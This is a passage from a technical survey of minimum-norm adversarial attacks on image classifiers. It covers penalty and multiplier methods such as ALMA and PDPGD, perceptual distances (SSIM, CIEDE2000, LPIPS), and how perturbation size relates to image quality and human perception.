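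Without the blend, μ would jump to 2.125 or 0.444. On one MNIST image that Rony and colleagues plotted, the unsmoothed weight spiked repeatedly, and each spike let the penalty dominate and enlarged the perturbation. The final L2 distance for this single image was 2.13 without smoothing and 1.71 with it. Smoothing also slows the weight's response, so Rony and colleagues keep only 50% of the old weight when the budget is 100 iterations.

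They chose P2 because it reacts strongly. A more common quadratic penalty had been more reliable in an earlier comparison of augmented Lagrangian methods, but its slope at h = 0.5 is only 1.5, compared with 2.125 for P2. In their tests, the quadratic penalty raised μ too slowly, so the attack kept failing and kept increasing ρ instead. A larger ρ helps to change the label but leaves a larger perturbation.

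ALMA sets the learning rate for each image so that the first step increases the distance by a fixed amount, 0.1 under L2 and 0.5 under L1. The rate stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its starting value. The first-step increase is the main setting to choose for a new distance measure, including a perceptual one. Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the distance the user expects to find.

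The same principle extends to tasks with many constraints, such as segmentation. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, so an attack may have to change a very large number of labels. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) adapts the augmented Lagrangian to more than a million constraints and minimises the L∞ distance.

### Primal-dual attacks

*PDPGD* (2021) treats the Lagrangian as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to lower D + λf, and the other changes the weight λ to raise it. λ therefore rises while the classifier is right, because f is positive, and falls once the classifier is wrong and f is negative. Both players move at every step, and no extra penalty term changes the shape of the objective.

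In the two-pixel example with squared L2 distance, let t be the distance moved down the gradient. The Lagrangian is t² + λ(1 − 5t), and each step makes two changes:

- t decreases by its learning rate times (2t − 5λ).
- λ increases by its learning rate times (1 − 5t).

Both changes are zero only at t = 0.2 and λ = 0.08. With learning rates of 0.1 for t and 0.01 for λ, and both starting at zero, the image crosses the boundary on step 17 at a distance of 0.202. The weight has grown to 0.093 by then, so the image keeps moving to a distance of 0.221 before the weight falls enough for it to move back. t and λ spiral in towards the solution.

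A deep network may have no such resting point. In the earlier example of a duality gap, where the margin drops ten times as fast beyond the boundary, there is none at a distance of 0.2, so the updates would keep moving the image back and forth across the boundary. The attack can still produce a good result if it stores the closest adversarial example it finds, because the image passes near the boundary on every crossing.

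The method for L2 is primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD). Non-smooth norms require the proximal version, PDPGD, which takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then a proximal step. The proximal step solves exactly for the point that best balances a smaller norm against staying close to where the gradient step ended.

For L1, the proximal step is the shrinkage step from EAD. For L∞, it lowers the largest changes to a common level. If the changes are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1 and the step may remove 0.15 in total, the result is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This avoids the problem with the simple L∞ penalty, where reducing one large change let another grow. For L0, the standard proximal step sets every change below a threshold to zero. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues replaced it with a smoother penalty to get sparser perturbations.

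### Distances and costs

In 2021, Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with the other attacks on three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. In each set, one model was trained normally and two were trained adversarially. The table gives the geometric mean of the median distances for the three models in each set. EAD is the elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues.

| Attack and iterations | L2, CIFAR-10 | L2, ImageNet | L1, CIFAR-10 | L1, ImageNet |
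|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 | – | – |
| EAD, 9 × 1,000 | – | – | 5.44 | 12.83 |
| DDN, 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 | – | – |
| FAB, 1,000 | 0.41 | **0.35** | 3.78 | 8.88 |
| FMN, 100 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 8.43 |
| FMN, 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 | **3.54** | **7.58** |
| ALMA, 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.31 | 19.79 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | **0.38** | **0.35** | 3.69 | 12.10 |

ALMA reached a median L2 perturbation of 0.38 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 forward passes per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used about 8,000 to reach 0.40. Giving the older attack ten times as many iterations did not improve either of its medians. ALMA's lead over FMN is small, about 4% on the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. A targeted Auto-PGD attack with a binary search over the budget matched ALMA on CIFAR-10 and was slightly better on ImageNet, at 0.34, but took more than 5,000 forward passes.

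On ImageNet, FMN's median L1 perturbation is much smaller than ALMA's, 7.58 compared with 12.10. FMN's lower success rate, 94% compared with 100% for ALMA, does not explain its lower medians, although Rony and colleagues say it does. They read the medians off robust accuracy curves, which count a failed attack as an image that no perturbation size can fool, so failures can only raise a median. FMN found much smaller perturbations for typical images but none for about one image in sixteen. More iterations did not help, as its success rate was 94.3% after 100 iterations and 93.9% after 1,000.

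ALMA also needs enough iterations for its weight to settle. With only 100 iterations, the median L1 norm of its perturbations on ImageNet was 19.79, worse than the 13.87 that EAD reached with nine rounds of 100 iterations.

### Choosing between a moving radius and a moving weight

Attacks with a moving radius suit standard norms and cases where few queries are available. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, FMN came within 10% of its final L2 distance after 28, 23 and 7 queries on the three CIFAR-10 networks. DDN was faster, at 13, 20 and 4. These attacks also have few settings and don't need to balance loss against distance. DDN is the simplest choice for L2. FMN covers all four norms, but an evaluator should check its success rate and rerun any failures with another attack or from a misclassified starting image.

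A moving weight is the better choice if the distance has a gradient but no convenient projection. ALMA was also the more dependable attack in the 2021 comparison, with a 100% success rate at 1,000 iterations under both norms on both datasets. However, it has more parts that can go wrong and should run for closer to 1,000 iterations than 100. Its published version doesn't cover L0 or L∞, for which PDPGD is the natural alternative.

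An evaluator who can run several attacks should combine the two approaches. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide 12,000 queries among attacks. ALMA and PDGD received about three quarters of the queries for L2, while APGDmin and FMN received about 70% for L∞ and over three quarters for L1.

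## Replacing pixel norms with perceptual distances

Almost all the attacks described so far measure a perturbation by the size of its entries, regardless of which pixels or colours they belong to. However, a viewer may notice one change and miss another of the same size. Perceptual distances are meant to follow human vision. An attack can minimise one in place of D, but this usually rules out the simple projections that pixel norms allow.

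### Equal norms, different appearance

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) altered a greyscale photograph of boats in five ways, adjusting each change to give a mean squared error of 210 on the 0-to-255 scale. All five versions are therefore at the same L2 distance from the original, with a root-mean-square difference of about 14.5 levels per pixel. The versions with shifted brightness or stretched contrast still show the scene clearly, while the blurred and JPEG-compressed versions have permanently lost detail.

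Colour also affects how visible a perturbation is. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel of a solid bright green patch, and the same noise to the blue channel of an identical patch. The two perturbations are the same size under every pixel norm, but only the noise in the green channel is visible.

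The two-pixel example shows how this affects the minimal perturbation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are now the blue and green values of a single pixel, and a viewer is three times as sensitive to green. A suitable distance is √(δ₁² + 9δ₂²). The L2 minimum, (−0.12, −0.16), has size 0.49 under this distance. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is now about (−0.278, −0.041), with size 0.30. Its L2 norm is 41% larger than that of the L2 minimum, but most of the change is in blue, where the viewer is less likely to see it.

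### SSIM: brightness, contrast and structure

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. Let a be a window of the original and b the same window of the altered image. Write μ for a window's mean, σ² for its variance and σₐᵦ for the covariance between the two windows, using the subscript β for b. The index is the product of three comparisons:

- brightness: (2μₐμᵦ + C₁) / (μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)
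- contrast: (2σₐσᵦ + C₂) / (σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)
- structure: (σₐᵦ + C₂/2) / (σₐσᵦ + C₂/2)

The product simplifies to

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)].

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The standard window is 11 pixels wide and gives more weight to its centre. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, so an attack minimises 1 − SSIM.

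The table gives the SSIM of a window with mean brightness 0.5 after each of two changes with the same L2 size, 0.05 per pixel. The noise is unrelated to the window's content.

| Change | Textured window (σ = 0.1) | Nearly flat window (σ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Minimising 1 − SSIM therefore moves noise into textured areas, where it is harder to see, and penalises uniform brightness shifts only slightly. The five boat images had equal squared error, but their SSIM scores were 0.99 for the brightness shift, 0.92 for the contrast stretch, 0.77 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression.

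Wang and colleagues defined the structural similarity index (SSIM) for greyscale images. For colour images, Rony and colleagues average SSIM over the three channels in their ALMA attack, but this doesn't match how people see colour.

### CIEDE2000: colour difference

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the visible difference between two colours, published by the International Commission on Illumination. It compares colours in CIELAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Converting an image to CIELAB requires knowing which RGB standard the image uses. Image datasets rarely record this, so Rony and colleagues assume sRGB with a daylight white point.

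The formula re-expresses the two colour coordinates as chroma (how far the colour is from grey) and hue. With its three adjustable factors at their usual value of 1, it is

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)],

where ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The scaling terms S and the interaction term R come from studies of human viewers and depend on the colours. S_C, for example, grows with chroma, so a given shift in chroma counts for less in a vivid colour than in a dull one.

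As a rough guide, a colour difference below 1 is invisible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Above 10, the colours look plainly different. These thresholds apply to a pair of colours. To get one number for an image, Zhao and colleagues take the L2 norm of the differences at all its pixels. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 image changes by 0.5, the norm is 112, although no single difference is visible.

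A simpler option is L2 distance in CIELAB. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) builds perturbations directly in that space because the constraint is easy to handle and adds little computation. Zhao and colleagues point out that this distance matches human vision less closely than CIEDE2000 does.

### LPIPS: distance between features

SSIM and CIEDE2000 are fixed formulas. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, instead compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

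d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (uₗᵢ − u′ₗᵢ)‖₂².

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer l has Nₗ positions, and each position i has a vector with one entry per channel.
2. Rescale every vector to length 1. This gives uₗᵢ for the first image and u′ₗᵢ for the second.
3. Subtract the two vectors, multiply each entry by that channel's weight in wₗ, and take the squared length.
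4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With all weights equal to 1, they contribute 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) contribute nothing, because they point in the same direction.

To choose the weights and test the measure, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of small image patches. In the main test, people saw a patch and two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original. People's choices were 73.9% consistent with one another. Unweighted distances from three standard networks agreed with people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. SSIM did no better than L2 partly because the distortions included shifts and warps, which it was not designed to handle. None of the distortions came from an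 attack designed to keep the distance small.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) omits the learned weights from LPIPS and takes the square root of the total. An LPIPS of 0.5 in this version is therefore 0.25 in the unweighted form of the original formula, so a reported distance means little unless the evaluator also names the version and the network.

### Why projection is hard

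PGD and the moving-radius attacks rely on projections that are simple to compute for pixel norms. With a perceptual distance, the shape of the set of images within ε of the original depends on the original, and there is usually no formula for the point in the set nearest to a given image. Even in the blue-and-green example, where the set is an ellipse, finding that point means solving a fourth-degree equation. With LPIPS, the set may not be convex.

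Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate methods for bringing an image back within the perceptual distance limit ε. One searches by bisection along the straight line back to the original image. The other uses Newton's method. It divides the excess distance over ε by the local slope, moves that far down the gradient, and repeats, usually for two or three steps. Both methods return an image within the limit, but not necessarily the nearest one.

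Choosing the best step is also harder. PGD moves along the gradient or its sign because these directions raise the loss fastest for a given L2 or L∞ length. The best direction for a given LPIPS length depends on how every feature responds to every pixel, and the matrix describing these responses is far too large to invert. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) approximates the direction with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. If the projection takes ten bisection steps and the classifier also supplies the LPIPS features, each PPGD step needs 19 forward passes, compared with one for an ordinary PGD step.

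Penalty and multiplier methods put D in the objective instead, so they need only its value and gradient, which automatic differentiation can compute for all three measures.

Perceptual distances also differ from pixel norms in scale, and a penalty weight that suits one measure may be wrong for another by a factor of a thousand. For the increase in distance on ALMA's first step, Rony and colleagues chose 0.05 for CIEDE2000, 0.001 for LPIPS and 0.00003 for 1 − SSIM.

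Perceptual distances also differ in how D behaves near the original image. The squared form of LPIPS and 1 − SSIM are both flat there, like squared L2, so even a small c moves the image. The accumulated colour difference and the square-root form of LPIPS rise at a steady rate from zero, and their gradients are undefined at δ = 0. An attack that uses either of them must therefore start with a step on the loss or a little random noise.

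### Attacks on colour distance

Zhao and colleagues first replaced the squared L2 term in Carlini and Wagner's attack with the accumulated CIEDE2000 difference. The resulting attack, PerC-C&W, and the original both succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs in their test.

| Attack | Search | L2 | L∞, in levels | Accumulated colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 × 100 | 1.32 | 8.8 | 160 |
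| PerC-C&W | 3 × 100 | 2.77 | 14.3 | 150 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |

With the long search, the colour difference fell by 41% and the L2 distance rose by a third, much as in the blue-and-green example. With the short search, the L2 distance more than doubled and the colour difference barely fell. The colour term evidently makes the objective harder to optimise.

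Their second attack, PerC-AL, avoids the search for c by borrowing an idea from DDN. DDN shrinks a successful perturbation by rescaling it, which guarantees a smaller L2 norm. Colour distance has no such formula, so PerC-AL takes a gradient step on the distance instead:

1. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, take a step on the cross-entropy, with the gradient rescaled to length 1.
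2. If the label is wrong, take a step that reduces the accumulated colour difference, also with a rescaled gradient.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 256 levels.
4. At the end, return the successful image with the smallest colour difference.

(The printed algorithm stores the colour difference with a minus sign and then returns the image with the smallest stored value, which would be the most discoloured one.)

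The image crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, and each crossing gives the attack another chance to find a less visible perturbation. In a separate test on ImageNet with 1,000 iterations, *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) measured an accumulated colour difference of 91 for PerC-AL and 153 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, PerC-AL changed the image's low frequencies more, scoring 1.59 compared with 0.67 on the same paper's measure, so minimising one kind of visible difference can increase another.

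### A Lagrangian attack on LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues found that a penalty worked better than projection for LPIPS. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, LPA, solves the fixed-budget problem by maximising

(highest wrong logit − true logit) − λ·max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε).

Carlini and Wagner apply the hinge to the loss, while LPA applies it to the perceptual distance, which is penalized only when it exceeds ε. LPA also puts the weight λ on this penalty, so a larger λ more strongly discourages perturbations beyond ε.

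1. Add a small amount of random noise to the image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective and rescale it to length 1.
3. Take a trial step of length 0.1 in that direction to see how fast LPIPS grows, then choose the real step to have a set LPIPS size. This size starts at ε and shrinks to ε/10.
4. After a fixed number of steps, multiply λ by 10 if the image is outside the limit. Run five such rounds.
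5. If the final image is still outside, project it back approximately.

If a trial step of L2 length 0.1 raises LPIPS by 0.05, for example, LPIPS grows by 0.5 per unit of L2 length, so raising it by 0.2 takes a step of L2 length 0.4. This calculation relies on the square-root form of LPIPS, which grows in proportion to step length when the step is small. The squared form grows with the square of the step length, so the estimate would be wrong.

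In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that networks trained against pixel-norm attacks were still vulnerable to the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under an L∞ attack but 0% under LPA, and one trained against L2 attacks kept 41.0% under an L2 attack but 0.5% under LPA. They chose the perturbation budgets so that viewers noticed the different attacks about equally often, so greater visibility does not explain the drops.

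### ALMA against the specialised attacks

In 2021, Rony and colleagues compared ALMA, which updates the image and the multiplier together, with PerC-AL on CIEDE2000 and with LPA on LPIPS. As a baseline for each distance, they also used that distance in Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nine rounds of 1,000 iterations. LPA needs a budget ε, so they ran a binary search for the smallest ε at which it succeeded.

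The table gives median distances, with LPIPS in hundredths. The specialised attack is PerC-AL with 1,000 iterations for CIEDE2000 and LPA for LPIPS.

| Distance and network | Penalty baseline | ALMA, 1,000 iterations | Specialised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet, ordinary | 0.80 | **0.13** | 1.07 |
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet, L2-trained | 1.64 | **1.34** | 6.07 |
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet, L∞-trained | 2.05 | **1.46** | 6.12 |
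| *Geometric mean* | 1.39 | **0.63** | 3.42 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.32 | **0.12** | 4.81 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | **0.50** | 1.01 | 5.06 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10, L2-trained | **0.64** | 1.82 | 6.42 |
| *Geometric mean* | **0.47** | 0.60 | 5.39 |

ALMA produced the smallest colour differences on all three ImageNet networks and all three CIFAR-10 networks. On the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, however, its colour differences were only 2 to 3% smaller than the penalty baseline's.

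Faulty code partly explains PerC-AL's poor result. Rony and colleagues checked its CIEDE2000 function against published test values and found errors that gave wrong distances and wrong gradients. This is consistent with their finding that PerC-AL's median was slightly larger after 1,000 iterations than after 100 on both adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The errors also cast doubt on the colour differences that Zhao and colleagues reported. Rounding may account for some of the remaining gap, since PerC-AL's published algorithm rounds the pixels at every step and ALMA's does not.

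The visibility thresholds do not apply to these medians. Rony and colleagues describe their measure as the same accumulated difference that Zhao and colleagues use, but their reported values are far too small. On the ordinary ImageNet network, ALMA's median L2 perturbation was 0.10. A perturbation of that length spread equally over the three channels of a mid-grey image would have an accumulated difference of about 5.6, but the reported CIEDE2000 median is 0.13. The code probably applies a different scale, but the ranking of the attacks should still hold because the same scale applies to all of them.

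The LPIPS averages don't show that the better attack depended on whether the network was adversarially trained. The penalty baseline beat ALMA on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, by a factor of two to three, and on both adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with medians of 2.22 and 1.68 compared with 2.90 and 2.11. ALMA won on the ordinary networks, and its tenfold lead on the ImageNet one (0.24 against 2.39) gave it the better ImageNet average, 1.13 against 2.07. The baseline used about 6,700 forward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet, while ALMA used 1,000.

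The baseline's 2.39 for the ordinary network is suspicious because it is the baseline's largest median LPIPS on ImageNet, and an ordinary network should be easier to fool than an adversarially trained one. The search probably failed to converge there, perhaps because its steps were too long for such small perturbations.

LPA's medians were five to nine times ALMA's on average. LPA was designed for a fixed and fairly large budget, and its starting noise may hurt it when the budget is tiny. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an L2 norm of about 0.55, which is more than ALMA's typical L2 perturbation of 0.38. The attack has to remove most of that noise to get close to the original image.

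Rony and colleagues also ran ALMA on 1 − SSIM, but knew of no other gradient-based attack to compare it with. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the median distance was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, that puts SSIM only about eight rounding steps below its maximum of 1, so precision limits how well the attack can distinguish its best candidates.

### Fooling the measure

Among the perturbations that change the label, an attack that minimises a distance tends to select those whose visibility the distance underestimates. In 2004, Wang and colleagues showed how far a gradient search can move a perceptual score. They added noise to the boat photograph, which lowered its SSIM to 0.30, and then followed the gradient of SSIM while holding the mean squared error fixed. Maximising SSIM raised the score to 0.93, and minimising it lowered the score to −0.54. The high-scoring image did preserve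 the local structure of the original, so its score was justified, but the same kind of search can also find images that SSIM scores too highly. For example, if 1% of the windows are ruined and score 0 while the rest are untouched, the average is still 0.99, the same score as the harmless brightness shift.

LPIPS has a deeper problem, because it is computed by a neural network of the kind that adversarial examples fool. The usual choice is AlexNet, the network that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013. Its features can go wrong in two ways:

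- **A visible change may barely alter the features.** The attack then reports a small distance for a perturbation that people can see. The rescaling in step 2 of LPIPS creates one such opening, since a change that makes a feature vector longer without turning it costs nothing.
- **An invisible change may alter the features a great deal.** The attack then avoids a perturbation that nobody would notice and settles for one with a smaller LPIPS, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

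The second error is a particular risk when the classifier under attack also supplies the features, an arrangement that Laidlaw and colleagues call self-bounded. To change the label, a perturbation has to change the classifier's later features, and LPIPS counts much of that change as visible difference. For their evaluations, they used a separate AlexNet because its distances best matched what viewers noticed, with a correlation of 0.94 across seven attacks, including LPA and PPGD, at three strengths each. This is some evidence that LPIPS tracks human perception under attack, but the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, which can hide failures on individual images. The perturbations also only had to stay within a budget, which is a weaker test of LPIPS than an attack that minimizes it.

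An evaluator can test whether an attack has exploited the network used to compute LPIPS by minimising LPIPS with one network and measuring the result with another. Distances from AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet matched human judgements about equally well in tests by Zhang and colleagues, so none is an obviously worse choice. Suppose an attack minimises LPIPS with AlexNet. If its distance is much smaller than an ordinary L2 attack's when measured with AlexNet but not with VGG, it has probably exploited AlexNet. A much smaller distance on both networks is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. L2 and CIEDE2000 don't depend on learned features, so a perturbation that is tiny under LPIPS but large under both is worth inspecting by eye.

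## The trade-off between attack strength and image quality

A minimal perturbation is just large enough to change the predicted label. An attacker may also want a particular wrong label, a wide margin between that label and the others, or an example that fools a second model, all of which require a larger perturbation. Most papers report the size of the perturbation as a norm, which is hard to picture. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in decibels (dB), is easier to compare across datasets.

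### From L2 distance to decibels

PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE):

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(peak² / MSE).

For pixels between 0 and 1, the peak is 1 and the mean squared error is ‖δ‖₂²/n, where n is the number of values in the image. Therefore

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(n / ‖δ‖₂²).

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means the adversarial image is closer to the original, and doubling the perturbation lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB. If every value in an 8-bit image changes by one level, the PSNR is 48.1 dB. The table gives the PSNR equivalents of the average L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 for random target classes.

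| Dataset | Values per image | Mean L2 distance | PSNR | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.76 | 24.0 dB | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.33 | 44.5 dB | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.96 | 54.6 dB | 0.5 |

The ImageNet perturbations have almost three times the L2 norm of the CIFAR-10 ones, yet their PSNR is 10 dB higher because the change is spread over 87 times as many values. If an image's width and height are doubled by repeating each pixel, and the perturbation is enlarged in the same way, the picture looks the same but the L2 norm doubles because every change is counted four times. PSNR does not change, because the number of values, n, also quadruples. An L2 norm of 1 therefore means a typical change of 9 levels on MNIST but only half a level on ImageNet.

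(Converting an average norm is not quite the same as averaging PSNR over images. The average PSNR is at least as high as the converted figure.)

PSNR has the same limitations as L2. The five altered boat photographs with equal squared error all have a PSNR of 24.9 dB, although their SSIM scores range from 0.69 to 0.99. PSNR is useful for comparing similar perturbations, such as those from one attack at several settings, but it can't show whether anyone would notice them.

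### The price of a chosen target

An untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong class is closest. Converting Carlini and Wagner's other averages shows how much image quality the attacker loses by targeting a particular class instead. For ImageNet, the easiest and hardest classes come from a sample of 100 classes.

| Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | Easiest to hardest |
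|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.3 dB | 24.0 dB | 20.6 dB | −5.6 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.3 dB | 44.5 dB | 40.7 dB | −9.5 dB |
| ImageNet | 64.2 dB | 54.6 dB | 47.4 dB | −16.8 dB |

The gap is widest on ImageNet, where having more classes makes it more likely that one is very close and another very far. The CIFAR-10 gap is probably overstated, because that network was only 80% accurate and an image it already mislabels needs no change to reach its easiest class. If a fifth of the distances in the easiest-class average are zero, excluding them raises the average from 0.17 to about 0.21 and shrinks the gap to about 7.6 dB.

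The extra distortion needed to reach a harder target class also depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels (0.05% of the image) for the easiest class and 5,200 (5.8%) for the hardest. For the L∞ attack, the average distance rose only from 0.004 to 0.01.

### The price of κ and c

The confidence margin κ sets how far the wrong class must lead. If the score margin starts at m and falls at a constant rate, the perturbation has to be 1 + κ/m times as long as at κ = 0, and PSNR drops by

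20·log₁₀(1 + κ/m).

In the two-pixel example, where m = 1, setting κ = 1 reduces image quality by 6 dB and κ = 2 reduces it by 9.5 dB. With logits ten times larger, κ = 1 reduces it by only 0.8 dB.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner needed κ of about 20 before nearly all examples transferred to a second ordinary network, and 40 for a distilled one. For a digit whose margin starts at 10, the formula gives a drop in PSNR of 9.5 dB at κ = 20 and 14 dB at κ = 40. These are rough estimates, because a deep network's margin doesn't fall steadily over such distances. The average MNIST perturbation has a PSNR of only 24 dB even before κ is raised. Such low quality also makes the benefit of κ harder to judge, because the random noise that sometimes fooled commercial vision services had a PSNR of about 20 dB.

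Raising κ makes the misclassification more confident, but raising the penalty weight c beyond the point where the attack succeeds has no benefit and can make gradient descent overshoot. In the 2016 comparison of objectives, the probability loss f4 needed very large weights, and its successful perturbations were about 7 dB worse than those of the logit hinge.

Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how SSIM or LPIPS changes with κ or c, so evaluators who want one have to measure it themselves.

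### The same budget in fewer places

An attack can also make an image look worse without using a larger budget. Changing every value by 4 levels and changing a third of the values by 12 both give an average change of 4. The mean squared error is 16 in the first case and 48 in the second, so PSNR falls from 36.1 to 31.3 dB.

Shirian and Vadaei tested an attack that concentrates its budget on purpose. They allowed an average change of 4 levels per value, with a cap of roughly 12 levels on each pixel. Their attack first measures how strongly the true class's logit responds to each pixel of the original image, then scales these scores to average 1. It adds the following reward to the cross-entropy:

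(λ/B)·Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ|

Here Mᵢ is the importance score, B is the total L1 budget and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The code uses a smooth approximation to |δᵢ|. Changing a pixel with a score of 3 is rewarded, and changing one with a score of 0.5 is penalised. If 1 is not subtracted, larger changes are rewarded everywhere, and on CIFAR-10 this reduced the success rate to 3.9%, below the 10.2% achieved with no guidance.

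The table compares the guided attack with Auto-PGD using cross-entropy, with results averaged over the robust models for each dataset. Lower SSIM or higher LPIPS means a more visible change.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Mean change, levels | Largest change, levels | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD | 11.5% | 4.000 | 11.5 | 0.981 | 0.0022 |
| CIFAR-10, guided | 20.3% | 3.907 | 16.8 | 0.955 | 0.0030 |
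| CIFAR-100, Auto-PGD | 22.6% | 4.000 | 11.5 | 0.978 | 0.0026 |
| CIFAR-100, guided | 33.8% | 3.959 | 16.2 | 0.954 | 0.0039 |
| ImageNet, Auto-PGD | 29.2% | 4.000 | 13.3 | 0.947 | 0.0424 |
| ImageNet, guided | 44.5% | 3.968 | 16.9 | 0.937 | 0.0506 |

On CIFAR-10, the guided attack changed the pixels slightly less on average than Auto-PGD and succeeded almost twice as often, but its 1 − SSIM was more than twice as high. It put 28% of its total change into the most important tenth of the image, compared with 11% for Auto-PGD. Image quality was also lower when Shirian and Vadaei compared only images on which both attacks succeeded, so the harder images on which only the guided attack succeeded don't explain the drop.

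Concentrating the perturbation budget further eventually stops helping. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate rose from 10.2% without guidance to 20.6% at λ = 0.35, then fell to 14.7% at λ = 1, even though the share of the perturbation in the top tenth kept rising.

The guided attack beat the best of three comparison attacks on all ten models, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. A version of Auto-PGD designed for L1 did better still under the same limits. It succeeded on 32.6% of images against one CIFAR-10 model, compared with 18.0% for the guided attack, and on 69% against an ImageNet model, compared with 36%. Shirian and Vadaei don't give SSIM or LPIPS for the L1 version, so it is unclear whether it reduced image quality more or less than the guided attack did.

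### What people notice

It takes experiments with people to find out whether an SSIM of 0.955 looks different from one of 0.981. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to name the digit or object in small images. Each person saw original images, adversarial images designed to mislead only the network, or adversarial images designed to mislead people as well.

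| Size of the change | Originals | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. For L0, a member of the team edited the digits by hand until the network failed and the digit looked like a different one. For the other two norms, the researchers steered the attack towards high SSIM in one group and low SSIM in the other. The two L2 groups have the same PSNR, 19.3 dB, but people's accuracy differed by 32 points.

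These limits are generous, since an L2 distance of 6 is 18 times Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 average. Sharif and colleagues show that a norm limit of this size can't guarantee that two images look alike, but they point out that this doesn't mean earlier adversarial examples were visibly altered. They also cite slightly shifted and rotated images that still look like the originals, even though their L2 distance of at least 15.8 puts the PSNR below 11 dB. SSIM was unreliable too, at only 0.36 for one of those shifted pairs but 0.89 for photographs of two different animals.

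A person can notice a perturbation and still name the object correctly. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for the point at which a change becomes just noticeable. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they saw a difference. Each photograph had ten perturbations, two of them from attacks on Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner also used. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed every attention check.

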